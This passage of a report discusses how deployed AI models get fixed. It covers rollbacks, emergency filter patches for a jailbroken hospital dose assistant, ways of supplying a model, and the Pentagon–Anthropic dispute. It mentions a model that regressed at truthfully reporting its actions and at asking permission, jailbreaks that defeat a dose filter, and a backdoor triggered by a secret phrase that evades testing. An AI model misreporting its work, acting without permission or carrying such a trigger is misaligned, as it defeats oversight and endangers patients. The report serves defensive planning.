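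After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence was qualitative. In September 2026 it withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) reports that the model had got worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting. OpenAI therefore now stops some releases because of how a model behaves, although this case doesn't show that testers' unease alone would be enough.

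### When a rollback brings back the flaw

Withdrawing a failed safety patch usually leaves the model with the flaw that the patch was meant to fix. The GPT-4o rollback seems to have had a related problem, even though the update wasn't a safety patch. OpenAI said the earlier version gave more balanced responses, but The Decoder reported that it dated from March and had its own problems with sycophancy. In March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

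The hospital should therefore restart containment before the software company rolls back the filter. To do this quickly, it needs:

- a working switch for blocking dose questions;
- a pharmacist on each shift who can take over the checks;
- a notice to nurses that staff can send immediately.

These should stay ready at least until the fix has passed its full validation. By the earlier formula, being able to withdraw the fix quickly also justifies a shorter test before release.

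They should also test the switch. In December 2025, the internet company Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a serious software vulnerability. The change was incompatible with an internal testing tool, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that updated the whole network within seconds. They had never used that switch on this type of rule, and it exposed an old bug. For about 25 minutes, the bug affected websites that account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles (Cloudflare, 2025).

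After the outage, Cloudflare planned to make more of its systems "fail open", which means letting traffic through when a check breaks. That makes sense for many websites, but if a dose filter fails open, the jailbreak works again without anyone noticing. When the filter breaks, it should hold doses and alert both the company and the pharmacists, who may suddenly have hundreds of answers to check.

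Some faults in a fix don't justify a rollback. If the filter holds too many legitimate doses but pharmacists can release them within minutes, it may be safer to keep the filter and add another pharmacist for a few days. But if the fix is giving wrong doses, the hospital should return to the old version with its containment measures in place.

### Work to finish after an emergency release

Since FedRAMP sets no date for the assessment after an emergency release, the company and the hospital should set their own deadlines for the postponed work and name a person for each task. The table lists suggested deadlines for the dose assistant.

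| Task | Deadline | What counts as finished |
|---|---|---|
| Check that every hospital has the fix | The day of full release | A second engineer compares the version running at each hospital with the customer list |
| Repeat the attack | The same day, then weekly and after every change to the model | The original attack and new variants fail on each hospital's live system, using a fictional patient |
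| Record the reasons | Within 2 days | The record gives the evidence, the decision, who made it, and what nobody had tested |
| Complete the postponed validation | Within 30 days | A reviewer who did not build the fix approves it; otherwise, containment resumes |
| Replace temporary measures | Within 90 days | A lasting fix is in place and validated, and staff have ended the extra checks it makes unnecessary |

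The check of each hospital should cover every model version it still uses. In August 2025, a change to the software that runs Anthropic's models made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours. Anthropic reversed the change for that model and then found that Claude Opus 4.0 had the same problem (Willison, 2025).

The written record should also cover whether the flaw is a sign of a wider weakness. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after staff accidentally left test data in a trading system. It took steps to prevent that mistake, but the SEC found that it had not broadly reviewed its protection against erroneous orders. The dose assistant's reviewers should look for problems beyond false claims of a specialist's approval.

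Temporary measures are easy to leave in place for too long. CrowdStrike first prevented a repeat of its crash by banning files that checked the 21st value. It then corrected the program itself, and in its report of 6 August it gave dates for the remaining repairs, the last being 19 August. Cloudflare was slower, although an outage on 18 November 2025 had shown the danger of sending changes to its whole network at once. The company had planned to release such changes gradually but had not finished the work when the December outage began.

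## Agreeing before a flaw is found who may change the model

The software company could add its dose filter because it owns the program around the model, but it only rents the model. The AI developer may change that model after the hospital has validated it, or retire it while nurses still depend on it. On a closed network, the developer may have a repair ready but no way to reach the copy that needs it.

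If a hospital hasn't established who may change what before a jailbreak appears, it will lose hours finding out. This authority depends mainly on where the model runs and who holds its weights.

### Four ways to supply a model

The speeds below are rough estimates for changing the model or the developer's own filters. They leave out any regulator's approval.

| Arrangement | Who can patch it | How fast | Who learns of a change | Main danger |
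|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service that the developer updates | The AI developer | Hours for a filter, days or weeks for the weights | The developer; customers may hear afterwards or not at all | An unwanted change on an ordinary day |
| Pinned version on the developer's servers | The developer, by changing a filter or offering a new version | Hours for a filter, weeks for customers to validate a new version | Customers know when they switch versions, but may not hear about filters | Retirement of the version |
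| Copy inside the customer's network | The developer supplies a replacement; the customer tests and installs it | Weeks or more | Both | A known flaw stays in use during testing |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy, the skill and the legal right | Days to weeks, depending on the staff | Whoever makes the change | Nobody has to supply a repair |

A live service gets repairs to customers fastest. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update without users having to do anything, but the faulty update had reached them the same way.

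Downloadable weights give the customer the most control. The software company could keep the same model for as long as it liked, retrain it, or attach an adapter like those that Lowet and Kurzeja tested. It would also take over the AI developer's work of finding flaws, training against them and checking for side effects. Few makers of hospital software have the staff for this. The company also needs a licence that allows changes. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that the US Defense Department needs contractors to grant it the rights to modify military AI systems, whether or not the contractors take part in the work.

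In all four arrangements, the software company can still change its own system prompt, filters and surrounding program, so it can contain most flaws without changing the model.

### What a pinned version keeps fixed

Suppliers' public terms deal mostly with the model and its retirement. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation that a dated version would not change, and that it would give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI advised customers to pin working products to dated versions. Microsoft, which also rents out OpenAI's models, let customers choose whether to move to a newer version automatically or have their service stop on the retirement date. Suppliers can revise such terms, so the hospital should have the current ones written into its contract.

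Sixty days may be too short for a medical device. Unless a PCCP covers the new model, FDA's review alone could take longer than that, and the device manufacturer would first need time to test the model. Late in 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but this does not oblige Anthropic to keep running them for customers.

Pinning also does not freeze the developer's safety filters, which run separately from the model. When Anthropic loosened the biology filter around Claude Fable 5, the change took effect without customers having to move to a new model. Most presumably welcomed it. But a filter could also become stricter overnight and stop a pinned dose assistant from discussing morphine, and the 60-day notice period would not apply.

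In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The dose filter would have the same problem if a new model wrote doses in a format it couldn't read. Pinning the March version of GPT-4 would have prevented the drop. The experiment on a single dated release of GPT-4o, whose result vanished between May and June 2026, is more worrying because the researchers had already pinned the model.

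The hospital can't stop such changes, but it can look for them by asking the model the same 200 questions every day. If a change alters 1% of answers, each daily run has an 87% chance of including at least one altered answer. Someone then has to repeat that question to check that the difference wasn't due to chance.

### An operator may not know what it is running

Health New Zealand assessed the security of Heidi, the note-taking assistant that Mindgard jailbroke. Under "Provenance & Version Tracking", the assessors wrote that they were "Unable to confirm where this model resides" and that the vendor had not clarified this. They set a February 2026 deadline for resolving the question. Marcus quoted the entry in *Heidi Health Model Residence*, an official information request from April 2026, and asked what the agency had done since. He suspected the entry was about where Heidi ran its model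 to produce answers.

This is one line in one assessment, and not knowing where a model runs is different from not knowing its version. But where it runs still matters for an urgent fix. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company may be able to change it, and the hospital needs to know whom to call. Heidi's maker says it noticed the jailbreak in December 2025, two months before the answer to the assessors' question was due.

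The Federal Reserve accepts in SR 26-2 that a bank, too, may never see the code, data or methods behind a supplier's model, but it still describes validating and monitoring the model as sound practice.

A hospital should therefore get five facts in writing before it starts using an assistant:

- the exact model version;
- the company that runs it, and where;
- the filters that the developer applies;
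- the version's retirement date;
- the people who can change each part.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most detailed public argument about who can change a model after delivery comes from a dispute over military contracts. The US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had used Claude Gov, versions of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

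On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation shut the company out of defence work. In a memo setting out the technical case, Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

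Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second case in April, that it had "no back door or remote kill switch". Once the department had installed a model on a secure network, Anthropic's staff could not log in, see how people used the model, switch it off or push "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes". The company could influence the model only before delivery, and the government then tested the model before approving it.

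Michael argued in a later declaration that Anthropic could also affect its models after delivery, and mentioned engineers with security clearance. Anthropic answered that only the department could give these engineers access, and that they would work under its supervision.

The government's main argument changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers then told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that live access was not the department's "true concern" and that the department feared a "poisoned" update.

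Two courts reached different results under different laws:

- On 27 August the district court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found the company's lack of access undisputed, and noted that many defence suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update if they wanted to. Nothing in the government's evidence explained why testing each new model would be inadequate. The court held that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.
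- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law from 2018, by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, and not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms.

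In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, criticised the appeals ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

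Anthropic has the stronger argument about live access, since the government stopped relying on that claim in the district court. The concern about updates is harder to dismiss because tests cover only a sample of inputs, so a model trained to misbehave after one secret phrase could pass all of them. But this is true of any supplier's model, and neither the memo nor the later declarations contain an example of Anthropic attempting it.

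### Protection from unwanted changes slows wanted ones

Suppose an analyst finds a jailbreak in a model on a classified network. Anthropic can't see the analyst's prompts, so it depends on the department to report the flaw. A monitor in Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Because Anthropic can't patch the installed weights, it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Cloud companies and the department then test the new model before anyone may use it in operations.

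Each of these steps also protects the department from a change it doesn't want, since a supplier without access to the model can neither sabotage nor repair it.

Anthropic's ordinary commercial service has fewer barriers. In 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with how the company resolved the problem.

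The earlier worked example can show which arrangement does less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a live service changes 12 times a year, and each change has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault in the dose assistant. As before, a fault does 30 units of harm a day for three days. The expected harm from unwanted changes is

12 × 0.05 × 30 × 3 = 54 units a year.

A copy inside the hospital's network avoids all of this. But suppose two jailbreaks a year need a new model, and each repair arrives 30 days later than it would on the live service. If a is the harm that one of these flaws does each day, the extra delay costs

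2 × 30 × a = 60a units a year.

Without containment, a is 2 and the delay causes 120 units of harm, more than twice the harm from unwanted changes. With containment that removes 90% of the harm, a is 0.2 and the delay causes 12 units. The two arrangements cause equal harm when a is 0.9.

The live service also becomes safer if the hospital watches it closely. If daily tests and alert pharmacists let staff catch and contain a bad change within six hours, the expected harm from unwanted changes falls from 54 units to 4.5. In this example, the hospital's ability to notice and contain trouble therefore matters more than which arrangement it chooses, and a hospital that can't do either should be wary of both arrangements.

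For the dose assistant, a pinned version with the company's own filter around it seems a sensible compromise. The model stays mostly stable, and the company can contain a flaw the same day without waiting for the AI developer.

### When the model disappears

The dispute also shows how suddenly an agency can lose access to a model. On the afternoon of Friday 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The General Services Administration, which buys services for other agencies, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital network, suspended access on 3 March. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which it should have done before the order came. The Defense Department, by contrast,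 gave itself 180 days to remove the products.

FedScoop reported that two NASA chatbots built on Claude, one still planned, might not have another model to switch to immediately. A pinned version would not have helped. A copy inside an agency's network could technically have kept running, but the order covered those copies too. The district court ruled against the government six months later, too late for staff who needed an answer right away.

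A second model from another supplier is useful only if the software company has already tested it with the assistant's prompt, tools and filters. It may also share the flaw, as the products in the CERT Coordination Center's notice did, so the hospital still needs a way of working without any model.

### A plan for three signatures

The plan below is for a dose assistant that runs on a pinned version. The time limits are suggestions, and each party should first run a drill to check that it can meet them.

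| Item | AI developer | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contacts** | A safety engineer, on call day and night, who can change the developer's filters | An on-call engineer who can restore an earlier prompt or filter | A duty pharmacist who can switch off dosing without asking anyone |
| **Flaw reports** | Replies within 2 hours and passes on similar reports from other customers | Repeats the attack and lists the affected sites within 4 hours | Sends the exact wording, time and version, without patient names, and saves the logs |
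| **Emergency fixes allowed without consent** | Tighten a filter against a serious danger, but never alter the pinned weights | Hold back answers, add a filter, or restore a tested prompt, but never swap the model | Switch off a function or require a pharmacist's check |
| **Tests before release** | The attack, its variants, and 200 legitimate clinical questions from the software company | The four-hour test of the whole assistant | Twenty questions about fictional patients on the live system, including palliative care |
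| **Notice** | Within 1 hour of an emergency filter change; 10 working days before a planned one; 12 months before retirement | Before an emergency fix if possible, and never more than 1 hour after | Nurses hear before they next use the changed function |
| **Fallback** | Keeps the pinned version running until its retirement date | Keeps a second model tested and ready | Keeps the drug list and pharmacy line ready, and practises using them twice a year |
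| **Full validation** | Hands over its test results within 10 days | Finishes its testing by day 25 | A reviewer who did not build the fix approves it by day 30, or pharmacists check every dose again |

The AI developer can tighten its filters without the hospital's consent because it may have to stop a danger that affects all its customers. It would probably refuse to give one hospital a veto. Prompt notice lets the hospital rerun its questions and switch off dosing if the stricter filter blocks too much.

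The plan should also explicitly rule out powers that nobody intends to give. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for exceptions to the two restrictions. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had offered contract wording disclaiming any veto over operations. Agreeing on such a sentence before anyone was angry might have removed one source of mistrust, though the disagreement over the restrictions themselves would have remained. For the dose assistant, the sentence could state that no supplier's permission is needed to switch a patient from the assistant's advice to a pharmacist's.

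Signing the plan does not replace a regulator's approval. If the assistant is a medical device, the company should check in advance each permitted emergency fix against the device's clearance and any PCCP, and remove any fix it could not legally release.

A single hospital may not persuade a large AI developer to go beyond its standard terms. Even the Pentagon, with an agreement worth up to $200 million, could not get the terms it wanted. The software company has more bargaining power because it buys for 20 hospitals, and it can make up for some missing promises itself. If the developer won't give notice of filter changes, for example, the company can run the fixed questions every hour to detect them. It can't make up for short notice of a model's retirement this way, so it should start validating the replacement as soon as the developer offers one.
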